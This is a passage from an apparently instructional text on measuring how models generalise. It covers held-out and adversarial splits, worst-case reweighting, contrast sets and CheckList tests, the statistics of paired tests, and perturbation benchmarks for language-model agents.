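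Adversarial splits can also be far too pessimistic. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, grouped social media posts by how a hate-speech detector represented them internally, and held out the groups farthest from the rest. They kept the share of hateful posts equal in the training and test sets, so a difference in that share can't explain the results. On posts from Reddit, F1 for the hateful class fell from about 82% on random splits to mostly between 0 and 25%. On a second dataset, scores fell to the level of random guessing or below. Yet on independent test posts from that second dataset, models trained on the new splits did about as well as models trained on random ones. A developer who used the split score to predict performance on typical posts might have rejected a detector that worked normally on them.

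### Holding out groups in decision data

TableShift, a benchmark by Gardner and colleagues, has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks built from public tables, including medical records and surveys. For each task, the developer trains a model on some groups and compares its accuracy on unseen rows from those groups with its accuracy on an unseen group. The accuracy drops below are for the best tuned version of a standard tree-based model.

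| Task | What separates the groups | Drop in accuracy (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of a home-equity credit line | A third party's estimate of risk | 22.6 | 2.9 |
| Death in intensive care | Insurance type | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients within 30 days | Admission source | 5.9 | 0.2 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | Race | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | 2.6 | 1.6 |
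| Income of at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which strong models showed a significant drop in accuracy on new groups. A hospital therefore can't use the benchmark to estimate how often a new patient group will lower a model's accuracy, though the benchmark does show that drops of several points occur in ordinary medical and financial data. None of the robustness methods they tried removed the gap between familiar and new groups, and those that narrowed it mostly did so by lowering accuracy on the familiar groups.

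The size of the drop was correlated with the change in how common each outcome was (0.71, where 1 is a perfect linear relation). Some of this correlation may arise because accuracy was the measure. A model that approves everyone is right 90% of the time in a group where 10% default and 75% of the time in a group where 25% default, although it is equally uninformative in both. In the credit-line task, the developer splits applicants by estimated risk, so the default rate is bound to differ between the groups.

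A 2026 update, *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues), tested nine tabular foundation models. These models learn from very many tables in advance, then make predictions for a new table by reading its training rows, without further fitting. The paper uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a measure that doesn't depend on how common each outcome is. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On three TableShift tasks, the paper reports AUC drops of between 0.003 and 0.060.

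One of the three tasks was the credit line, where Gardner and colleagues had measured a 22.6-point drop in accuracy. The comparison is rough because both the models and the measures differ, but it suggests that the models still ranked borrowers nearly as well in the new group, and that much of the lost accuracy came from a cut-off that no longer suited the default rate. A lender could correct this by moving the cut-off once it knew the new rate. Loza and colleagues' study is small, and their account is not entirely consistent. They write that every model degraded on every task but also report that some improved slightly on the unseen group.

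The gap between a model's score on a random split and its score on later data can depend on the period chosen. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) studies models that predict whether people will click on an item. With one training window, a simple model had an AUC of 0.7455 on a random split and 0.7320 on the nearest later test day. The difference was almost the same for two neural networks. With another training window, the simple model scored 0.7457 on the nearest test day, so the random-split score did not overstate its performance. Two or three days after that, random-split scores were higher by 0.009 to 0.019 for that window. A developer therefore can't correct random-split scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

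Adversarial splits for tables are newer. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies its best candidates, to cut connected regions out of 40 datasets with numerical outcomes. They ran the search against learning models to produce harder and harder splits, so it responds to models' errors, unlike the neighbour procedure above.

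Wider gaps in the training data are harder for a model to fill. Suppose the outcome rises and falls in waves as income increases. If the training data lacks only a narrow band of incomes, a model can estimate the missing part from the rows on either side. If the band is about as wide as a whole wave, those rows aren't enough to determine the shape. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that their own model, which adds up smooth curves for single features and pairs of features, lost less accuracy on the missing regions than LightGBM, a widely used tree-based model (p = 0.006). They designed both the model and the test, and they studied only cases where the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same, so their result doesn't extend to concept shift.

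### Holding out whole datasets

Many developers combine several datasets before they split the rows. A random split then puts rows from every source in both the training and test sets, and a model can use features that identify a source as a shortcut. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect for classifiers that separate malicious prompts to language models from harmless ones. The benchmark combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, and 11 of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts.

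One classifier had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on held-out rows from the same sources. When Fomin left out each dataset in turn, trained on the others and tested on the one left out, the AUC over all the predictions was 0.912. Across four language models that supplied the classifiers' inputs, the AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower than in cross-validation.

The AUC of 0.912 pools scores from many separately trained classifiers. If one classifier tends to give higher scores than another, pooling can lower the AUC even when each ranks its own prompts well. Accuracy on individual datasets avoids this problem, and it also fell, by 1 to 25 points on the six datasets with official test rows. The drop persisted on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, so single-class sources can't fully explain it.

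### Searching for the worst population

A tester who receives a finished model can't retrain it on new splits, but they can give the existing test rows different weights. This changes each condition's share w(c) in the weighted sum from the previous section, but not the model's accuracy a(f, c). Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness to Dataset Shift*, search for the weights under which a model performs worst, within limits that the tester sets.

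The tester first divides the variables into three sets. Z contains those whose distribution should stay fixed, W those whose distribution may change given Z, and V all the rest. The joint distribution then factors as

P(V, W, Z) = P(V | W, Z) · P(W | Z) · P(Z)

and only the middle factor may change. To study hospitals that order more blood tests for similar patients, for example, the tester puts patient characteristics in Z and the test order in W.

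The tester then chooses α, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that sets the size of the shift. The worst-case loss is

R_α = max over h of 1/(1 − α) · E[h(W, Z) · μ(W, Z)]

subject to E[h(W, Z) | Z] = 1 − α, with h between 0 and 1

where μ(W, Z) is the model's average loss on cases with those values, and h is the share of such cases to keep. The method thus keeps a fraction 1 − α of the population, chosen to make the loss as large as possible. The constraint makes it keep the same fraction of every kind of patient in Z, so it can't produce a bad result simply by filling the population with the very old.

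In an invented example, doctors order a test for 11% of patients in every group. The model is wrong on 10% of the patients who get the test and on 2% of those who don't, so its overall error is 2.9%. With α = 0.5, the worst half of the population includes everyone who got the test. They make up 22% of that half, where the error is 3.8%.

Using averages prevents the method from picking individual rows by their actual errors. Otherwise, it could select only the rows that a 95% accurate model got wrong and report an error of 100%. Subbaswamy and colleagues use part of the data to estimate how the loss depends on W and Z. They apply that estimate to rows left out of the fitting, select the worst kinds of case, and correct the result with the actual losses on those rows.

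Researchers tested the method on models that diagnose sepsis, using 10,000 held-out patients from one hospital's emergency department. Doctors there ordered a particular laboratory test for 11% of patients. Experts judged that no hospital would plausibly order it for more than half of patients, which corresponds to α = 0.79. The safety limit was the accuracy of a classifier that always gives the more common answer. A conventionally trained model fell below this limit once α passed 0.65. A second model, trained to be stable under changes in test ordering, stayed above it throughout the plausible range.

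A second hospital provided a check on real data. It had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them, which corresponds to α = 0.53. The conventional model's accuracy there was almost exactly the estimated worst case for that α. This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, and because a worst case is meant to be a limit, a much better score would have been equally consistent with the method.

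The result depended on what the tester allowed to change. When Subbaswamy and colleagues also let the mix of patients vary, both models fell below the limit even after small shifts. The estimates also become less certain as α grows, because they depend on fewer patients. At α = 0.95, only 500 of the 10,000 would remain.

### Conditions missing from the dataset

Reweighting can't give weight to a kind of case that never occurs in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model tested only on emergency patients. Its performance in intensive care remains unknown because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department. Re-splitting has the same limit. If every debt ratio in the lender's dataset is readable, no choice of test rows will reveal the loan model's weakness on unreadable ones.

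A dataset can also contain every value of each column but lack an important combination of values. Suppose that every online applicant in the lender's records has a short credit history and every branch applicant has a long one. No way of splitting or reweighting these records can show which of the two facts the model uses. To find out, the lender needs either new applicants who break the pattern or existing rows edited to change only one of the facts. Researchers took the first approach with images when they collected new test sets for the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 benchmarks.

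## Experiments that edit the test rows of trained predictors

If every online applicant in a lender's records has a short credit history, a tester can copy an online application, lengthen its credit history and compare the model's two decisions. The tester doesn't need a new model or a new applicant, but does have to know the correct decision for an application that nobody submitted.

Building such a test takes six steps:

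1. State how the decision should respond to the edit.
2. Choose the base rows.
3. Define the edit, including any other fields that have to change with it.
4. Fix how strong the edit will be.
5. Check that the correct decision for every edited row is still known.
6. Score each edited row together with its base row.

The tester should finish the first four steps before looking at the model's answers, because someone who has already seen an answer flip can usually think of a reason why the flip was acceptable.

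### What the decision should do

| Expectation | Edit to a loan application | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The decision stays the same | Income entered as $48,000 a year instead of $4,000 a month, with the correct unit | Any flip |
| The score moves in a known direction or stays where it is | Two missed payments added to the applicant's record | The estimated risk falls |
| The decision reverses | Debt payments raised from 15% to 65% of income, past the lender's 45% limit | Anything except approving the base row and declining the edited one |

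In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought the first two expectations from software engineering to language models. They call these invariance tests and directional expectation tests in their method, CheckList. In one directional test, they added phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets about airlines. The model's sentiment score was not supposed to become more positive, and they counted a failure only if it rose by more than 0.1. That tolerance is the tester's choice, and a smaller one would have produced more failures.

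Both kinds of test compare the model's outputs with each other, so they don't require the true outcomes. A lender can therefore use even declined applicants as base rows. Without outcomes, however, the tester can count flips but can't tell how many introduced errors and how many corrected them.

A good test suite includes both edits that should change the decision (reversal tests) and edits that shouldn't (invariance tests). A loan model that approves every applicant would pass every invariance test but fail every reversal test. A model that declines any application with an unusual value may do well on reversal tests, but it will fail invariance tests that make harmless changes to the format.

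### CheckList's failure rates

Ribeiro and colleagues arranged their tests in a grid, with a row for each capability, such as handling negation or typos, and a column for each kind of test. One column holds minimum functionality tests, short inputs that the tester writes from scratch, each with a known answer. They tried the method on three commercial sentiment services in November 2019 and on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. On film reviews, BERT had a held-out accuracy of 92.7% and RoBERTa 94.8%. The table gives some of the failure rates in percent.

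| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters (invariance) | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Replace a place name (invariance) | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a random web address or user name (invariance) | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Add a negative phrase (directional) | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Negate a negative expectation at the end, as in "but it wasn't" (from scratch) | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

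RoBERTa was only about two points more accurate than BERT on held-out reviews. It failed far less often than BERT on the late negations but more often when a negative phrase was the only change, and neither difference could be inferred from the accuracies.

Some of CheckList's high failure rates arose because the models had not been trained on the label being tested. BERT failed 94.6% of the tests that required a neutral prediction for sentences like "The company is Australian", and RoBERTa failed 81.8%. Their training data had only positive and negative labels, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of positive sentiment was between one third and two thirds. The failures still matter to anyone who wants to run the models on neutral tweets.

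In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment model also found new bugs, even though it had already tested the model extensively. These results support using CheckList to find failures, but they don't show how often users would run into them.

### Contrast sets

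Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, focused on edits that reverse the correct answer. (This is not the Gardner behind TableShift.) They were concerned about gaps in a dataset that a random split copies into the test set. For example, in a well-known dataset of sentence pairs, labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where one does follow. A model can use these words as shortcuts and still score well on held-out pairs.

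A contrast set is a group of small variations on one test row, usually with a different correct answer. In a dataset about the order of events, changing "once" to "before" in "once she was picked" reverses the order. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten language datasets. Models scored significantly lower on them than on the original test sets, by up to 25%. For many of the datasets, producing roughly 1,000 edited rows took about a week of one person's work.

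"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" also proposed a stricter score than accuracy, contrast consistency, which counts a set as correct only if the model is right on every version in it. Consistency falls as sets get larger, even when accuracy on each row stays the same, so scores from sets of different sizes are not comparable. For example, a model that is right on 90% of rows, with independent errors, gets all four rows of a set right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

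Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write its contrast sets by hand, without looking at a model's answers. They doubt that simple rules can produce edits that reverse the correct answer, because a program would often have to be able to solve the task already to detect whether an edit had changed it. This is easier for a lender with a written policy, because its program can raise the debt payments and calculate which side of the 45% limit each application falls on.

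*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* also acknowledges that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". A failure proves that the model is wrong near that row, but no finite set of edits can prove that it is right everywhere nearby. The paper adds that ordinary test sets have the same limitation.

### Choosing base rows and defining the edit

An edit often applies to only some of the held-out rows. For example, a tester can convert monthly income to yearly income only for applicants who gave a monthly figure, so the resulting flip rate covers only those applicants.

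Flips also tend to cluster near the cut-off, as with the sepsis alarm. A tester who picks rows near the cut-off will find more flips per row, but has to weight the results before reporting a flip rate for ordinary patients.

Defining the edit is hard because fields depend on each other. If a tester changes an applicant's age from 45 to 22 but leaves "20 years in current job" alone, the row becomes impossible. Other edits produce rows that are possible but unusual, such as cutting monthly income from $8,000 to $2,000 while keeping the repayments on a large mortgage. The training data may contain no such case, and the lender may never receive one.

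The tester can avoid odd rows by changing the related fields as well, but then can't attribute a changed decision to any one field. A tester might create a row for an online applicant with a long credit history because the lender's records contain none. A reasonable standard is that the case could occur, even if it is absent from the records.

Written rules can catch impossible rows, such as a job that started before the applicant was 14. To look for subtler faults, the tester can train a simple classifier to distinguish base rows from edited rows, without showing it the fields that were meant to change. If it succeeds, the editing program has left some other trace, such as the difference in numerical precision left by the code in the radio-telescope competition.

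### Edits of increasing strength

An edit can be mild or severe, such as one typo or ten, or a debt ratio raised to 46% or to 80%. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) studied how the strength of an edit affects more than 40 image classifiers. They generated pictures of objects with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and trained small add-ons that gradually push a picture towards a condition such as snow. The benchmark has 14 changes of weather and style, each at five strengths. The add-ons act only in the later steps of generation, so the scene keeps roughly the same layout as the snow gets deeper.

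For each picture, Dünkel and colleagues define the failure point as the lowest strength at which the classifier gives the wrong answer:

s = min{ S : f(X(S)) ≠ c }

where X(S) is the picture at strength S, f is the classifier and c is the correct class. The distribution of failure points shows whether a classifier gets worse gradually or breaks down all at once. A lender can do something similar by raising an applicant's debt payments in small steps and recording the ratio at which the model switches from approval to refusal. If the policy limit is 45% and the model usually switches at 60%, testing only at 80% would miss the problem.

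The ranking of the classifiers changed with the kind and strength of the shift. Suppose, for example, that model A loses one point of accuracy on mildly smudged scans and 30 points on severely smudged ones, while model B loses 6 and 12 points. If the tester weights both strengths equally, B has the smaller average loss, 9 points against 15.5. But if nearly all the lender's scans are mildly smudged, A loses less accuracy overall.

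### Checking that the answer is still known

A strong edit can destroy the thing the model is supposed to recognise. If added snow covers the whole car, "car" is no longer a fair answer. Dünkel and colleagues had people label a sample of generated pictures, then used the labels to check an automatic filter. The filter removed 88% of the pictures that no longer showed their class and 12% of those that still did. An earlier type of filter removed 90% of the bad pictures but also 36% of the good ones. Many of those good pictures were difficult, so discarding them made a standard classifier look more robust than it was. Testers who discard doubtful rows should therefore check whether they are also discarding hard ones.

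The image generator used for editing can affect a classifier's score even without added snow. The same classifier was right on 68% of pictures from the unmodified generator and on 74% after Dünkel and colleagues tuned the generator to imitate the original photographs. Measuring the effect of snow alone therefore requires comparing snowy and snow-free pictures from the same generator.

Editing a text can change the correct answer without anyone noticing. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o edit test sentences for four language tasks, then paid people to check the edits in two rounds. In the first round, four annotators judged whether each edit was the intended one and still made sense. The share that passed ranged from 50% for replacing a word with one that has a different prefix or suffix structure to 93% for rewriting in a casual style. In the second round, annotators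 worked out the correct answers again.

Adding a negation changed the correct answer in 53% of the sentiment sentences that annotators relabelled, and in 49% of the sentences that ask what a pronoun refers to. A tester who assumed that negation always changes the answer, or that it never does, would have mislabelled about half the rows. For example, "they" means Texas in "Rice beat Texas, even though they were the best team", but it means Rice in "Rice did not beat Texas, even though they were the best team". Annotators also disagreed about some of the new answers. A majority chose the same label for 84% of the negated sentiment sentences and 79% of the negated pronoun sentences.

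GPT-4o, which wrote the edits, was also one of the six models tested. When the task was to find names in a text, it often did better on the edited sentences than on the originals, unlike the other models. Otmakhova and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had rewritten the words around the names but not the names themselves, which made the names easier for it to find. They advise caution when the same model writes the edits and is tested on them.

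### Scoring the pairs

Suppose a tester converts monthly income to yearly income in 500 base rows. The correct decisions stay the same, and the model's results are as follows.

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before the edit** | 430 | 20 | 450 |
| **Wrong before the edit** | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| **Total** | 435 | 65 | 500 |

Let n be the number of pairs, b the number that became wrong and c the number that became right. Then

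Flip rate = (b + c)/n = 25/500 = 5%

Fall in accuracy = (b − c)/n = 15/500 = 3 percentage points

Standard error of the fall = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(25 − 0.45)/500 = 0.99 points

The 95% interval for the fall is 3 ± 1.96 × 0.99, or about 1.1 to 4.9 points. The flip rate formula works only when there are two possible decisions. If the model can also refer a case to a human, its decision can change from one wrong option to another, and the tester has to count those flips separately.

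McNemar's test asks whether the flips are lopsided. If the edit had no overall effect on accuracy, each of the 25 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c) = 15²/25 = 9

Values above 3.84 occur less than 5% of the time by chance, and a value of 9 or more about 0.3% of the time. (With so few flips, an exact calculation from coin tosses is safer. It gives 0.4%.)

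The other 475 rows count only toward the total, so pairing removes the variation that comes from some applications being harder than others. A tester who treated 90% and 87% as the accuracies of two unrelated samples of 500 would get an interval from −0.9 to 6.9 points and could not rule out that the edit had no effect.

McNemar's test, like a comparison of average accuracies, does not detect flips that cancel out. If 50 of 500 decisions changed from right to wrong and another 50 changed from wrong to right, the statistic would be zero even though 20% of decisions had flipped. Testers should therefore report the flip rate as well. If none of 500 independent pairs flipped, the true flip rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the 95% confidence level.

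A few bad labels can change the conclusion. Suppose a reviewer finds that in 10 of the 20 pairs that became wrong, the program's rounding of yearly income pushed the applicant over a policy limit, so the model was right to change its decision. Then only 10 pairs became wrong and 5 became right. The fall is 1 point and the McNemar statistic is 1.7, a difference that chance could easily produce. The reviewer also has to check the pairs that didn't flip, because some of them should have, and reviewing only the flips can only remove errors from the model's record.

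### Several edits of one base row

A tester might instead take 100 applications and write the income in each one five different ways, which again gives 500 edited rows. These rows are not 500 independent pieces of evidence, because the decision may flip under all five versions for an applicant close to the cut-off and under none for an applicant far from it.

If each base row has m edited versions, and the results within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent rows by the factor

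1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 5 and ρ = 0.6, the factor is 3.4, so the 500 edited rows carry about as much information as 147 independent ones. The interval for the same 3-point fall would run from about −0.6 to 6.6 points. The tester can get a correct interval without estimating ρ by averaging the five results for each applicant and treating the 100 averages as the data.

CheckList's templates raise the same problem. One of them has slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, as in "I didn't love the food". Three negations, ten verbs and 20 things would produce 600 sentences. A model that fails on all of them may have a single fault, counted 600 times. Adding new templates would provide more evidence than adding new words to the slots.

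Testing many edits also produces some significant results by chance. Otmakhova and colleagues tested six models on four tasks with 17 kinds of edit, which makes 408 comparisons. If none of the edits had any effect, about 20 comparisons would still have a p-value below 0.05 on average. Many of their isolated significant results could therefore be due to chance. Their finding on negation is much stronger, because all six models did worse at detecting contradictions in a dialogue after negation, each with a p-value below 0.01.

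### Edited hospital records and 15 kidney-injury models

D'Amour and colleagues used edited rows to compare models that performed almost the same on a held-out test. Using the records of 703,782 patients, they trained 15 neural networks to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The networks read each patient's record in chronological order. They differed only in the random seed and in the type of unit that carries information from one time step to the next.

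Each model's score was a normalised area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the alarm threshold changes. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that set off an alarm. On ordinary held-out records, the 15 models scored between 34.59 and 36.61 out of 100.

A hospital record reflects the hospital's routines as well as the patient's condition. Staff take blood at certain hours, and doctors order more tests when they are worried. A model can use the time of day or the choice of tests as a shortcut. To test for this, D'Amour and colleagues shifted the time of day in the test records, and in a second version they also removed laboratory tests.

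| Test records | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 34.59 | 36.61 |
| Time of day shifted | 34.74 | 36.21 |
| Time of day shifted and laboratory tests removed | 33.46 | 35.21 |

Shifting the time alone hardly changed the overall scores. Removing tests as well lowered the lowest score by 1.1 points and the highest by 1.4, so the overall range did not widen. However, the gap between the models' lowest and highest scores did widen within particular times of day. It was about 1.2 points on unedited records, 1.4 to 1.6 after the time shift, and 1.6 to 2.0 after both edits.

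The individual decisions varied more than these averages suggest. D'Amour and colleagues took two models that differed only in their random seed and listed the cases in which each one changed its decision after the edits. The lists overlapped little, so which patients gained or lost an alarm depended largely on the seed. If the edits had simply made certain patients harder to judge, many of the same patients should have appeared on both lists. This is a clear case of underspecification. A hospital that looked only at average scores would have no reason to prefer either model and would not know that its choice affected which patients gained or lost an alarm.

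Changing the time in a record supports a stronger conclusion than removing laboratory tests. The time change doesn't affect whether the patient had a kidney injury, so the recorded outcome is still the right answer. Removing tests doesn't change the outcome either, but it takes away evidence, so even an ideal model would have to revise some of its estimates. Some of the fall in the scores is therefore due to the missing evidence. A tester could estimate how much by training another model without the tests and scoring it on the same reduced records.

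### One hundred language models with nearly equal scores

In a second experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They started from five pretrained copies and trained each one 20 times for the task, changing only the random seeds. All 100 scored within 1 percentage point of each other on the standard test.

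They then ranked the versions by standard score and by score on each of a series of stress tests. The rank correlation between the standard ranking and each stress-test ranking ranged from about 0 to 0.43, where 1 means identical order. Even at 0.43, the standard ranking accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the stress-test ranking. Picking the version with the highest standard score would therefore have done little or nothing to ensure a good stress-test score.

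When 100 models lie within one point of each other, part of their order on the standard test is due to luck, and that part can't predict their order under stress. Models that are ten points apart might well keep their order, so held-out scores may still be useful for comparing models in general. The experiment applies directly to the common practice of training several copies of a model and keeping the one that scores a fraction of a point higher.

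The stress tests were also only weakly correlated with each other, so no single one could represent the rest. A lender whose model handles every way of writing an income still has to test what happens when the income is missing. The effect of an edit also depends on the task. Otmakhova and colleagues found that changing capital letters lowered the three smaller models' scores for finding names by between 11 and 17 points, on a scale close to percentage points. When the same models had to detect contradictions in a dialogue, the largest drop was about 4 points, and two of the models showed no change.

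## Experiments that perturb language models and agents making decisions

A lender can also give a general language model its applications and written lending policy, and ask for a decision. D'Amour and colleagues knew which rows their kidney-injury models had learned from, but the lender usually can't find out what text a general model was trained on. The lender can still measure accuracy on its applicants with a random sample of its own files. But setting aside random rows of a public benchmark doesn't help if the questions and answers were already online when the developer gathered the training text, because the model could recall an answer instead of working it out.

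A language model may also give different answers to the same application. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing each by a weighted random draw. Testers can set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero so that the model always takes the most likely token. Answers can still vary. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) attributes this remaining variation to chips that calculate in parallel at mixed precision and, in some models, to random routing between internal components. When approval and refusal are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change the decision.

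There are also more places to make an edit, as these examples for a refund agent show.

| What the tester edits | Example | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The request | "pls refund order 123 thx" replaces a full sentence | Same |
| The case | The customer has a different name | Same |
| The tools | The order database times out on the first call | Same, after another try |
| The environment | The database returns "Jan 15, 2025" instead of "2025-01-15" | Same |

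### New numbers in familiar problems

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues made an early attempt to keep models from relying on memorised answers. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, into templates and called the result GSM-Symbolic. According to *ExpHarness* (2026), each template specifies which names and numbers can vary and sets constraints that keep the problem valid. A program can then fill one template in many ways and calculate the new answers.

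*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeats the comparison for 15 small open models. These are four of the results, in percent correct.

| Model | Original questions, 2024 | Variants, 2024 | Original questions, rerun | Variants, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 50.0 | 25.6 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 60.0 | 39.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 87.0 | 79.4 |
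| Gemma 2 27B, instruction-tuned | 92.0 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 87.6 |

All 15 models did worse on the variants in both the 2024 figures and the rerun, but the median drop was 6.5 points in the 2024 figures and 3.4 in the rerun. Gemma 7B had the largest drop in the 2024 figures, 24.4 points, but dropped only 0.3 points in the rerun. Its 2024 variant score is identical to that of its instruction-tuned version, so one model's result may have ended up in both rows. There were only 100 original questions, so a typical drop amounts to three or four questions. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so a drop doesn't prove that a model had memorised the originals.

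Newer models still lose accuracy on some tests of this kind. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) built the variants with a program instead of handwritten templates. The program derives a formula from each problem, picks new small numbers, recalculates the answer and edits the text to match. DeepSeek-R1 (70B), Gemma4 (31B) and GPT-OSS (120B) lost between 12.16 and 25.82 points on GSM8K. On two collections of shorter, more regular problems, most scores stayed near or above 98%.

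These drops probably overstate the effect of the new numbers. Barker and colleagues edited only problems that a model had already solved, so the starting score was always 100%. A model that solves each problem on 95% of attempts would succeed on only 95% of second attempts at the unchanged problems, which would look like a 5-point drop. Any mistake in a recalculated answer would also count against the model. None of the three models was among the strongest commercial systems of 2026.

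### Rephrased requests, failing tools and new formats

For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University team tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them. The agents attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

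The team then made three kinds of edit. GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. A fault program interfered with tool calls with a probability of 0.2, mostly by simulating timeouts, server errors, rate limits and lost connections. A third program changed formats, for example by renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or turning "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM". For each kind of edit, the robustness score is

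R = min(accuracy with the edit / accuracy without it, 1)

Most models scored close to 1 for faults and format changes on τ-bench, and high on GAIA. The models differed much more when requests were rephrased. Most of the recent leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several models fell sharply on GAIA. The paper suggests that a customer-service agent has few valid actions, so a slight misreading often leads to the same action. In an open web search, the same misreading can lead the agent to the wrong sources, and later steps build on the mistake.

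The fault test was much milder than the probability of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the fault program itself retries the call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so the probability that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. The agent sees a failed call only 0.2 × 0.105 = 2.1% of the time. In a task with ten tool calls, about four runs in five would contain no visible failure. Only a tenth of the simulated faults involve incomplete, malformed or empty data, which an agent could mistake for a real answer. The high scores are good evidence that agents cope with occasional error messages, but weak evidence about how they handle a tool that is often down or returns bad data.

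The agents were also inconsistent across unperturbed runs of the same task. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, the paper scores its consistency as (2p − 1)² and averages this over tasks. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that issues the right refund in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

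### The cap at 1 and the 26 airline tasks

The cap in the robustness score hides improvements. Yousefi, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Prompt Perturbation on Reducing Bias and Hallucination*, had GPT-4 reword 40 logic questions about the order of objects. Claude 3's F1 score rose from 40.0% to 82.3%. The uncapped ratio would be 2.06, but the capped score would be 1, the same as for a model unaffected by the rewording. After a jump this large, a tester should check whether GPT-4 made the questions easier or gave away part of the answer.

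The cap also turns chance variation into an apparent loss. Suppose rephrasing has no effect, but by chance half the models get an uncapped ratio of 0.92 and the other half get 1.08. The average is 1, but capping lowers it to 0.96, as if rephrasing had reduced the models' accuracy by 4%. Like any comparison of averages, the ratio also doesn't show changes that cancel out. Testers can avoid these problems by reporting the uncapped ratio and the number of tasks whose results changed in each direction.

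Each of the 26 airline tasks is worth 3.8 percentage points. If a tester runs every task once before an edit and once after it, at least six tasks must newly fail, even if no task newly passes, for an exact test on the pairs to reach the usual 5% significance level. Six tasks are 23% of the airline set but less than 4% of GAIA. Even if no airline task failed after rephrasing, the true failure rate could be as high as about 11% at the 95% confidence level. Running each task five times reduces random variation within tasks but doesn't add new kinds of customer request. Part of the contrast between the two benchmarks may therefore arise because the airline set is too small to detect moderate effects.

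### Noise tuned to do harm

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses. They studied logs of user-agent conversations and sorted the problems into user noise and tool noise. User noise includes vague or contradictory requests, irrelevant details and changes of topic. Tool noise includes failed calls, truncated data, false facts, misleading content and unnecessary text.

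A language model then wrote the noise. Wang and colleagues repeatedly revised the model's instructions to find the ones that most reduced a strong reference agent's performance while keeping each task solvable. They then fixed these instructions and used them for all 24 models. The tests covered a quarter of each of two benchmarks with simulated users, τ²-bench (a successor to τ-bench) and VitaBench, plus 500 search questions with tool noise only. Each model attempted each task four times.

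Success rates on τ²-bench, in percent, were as follows for four of the models with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

| Model | No added noise | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 87 | 56 | 78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 61 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 57 | 65 |
| o3 | 70 | 57 | 68 |
| Average of all models and modes | 64 | 42 | 56 |

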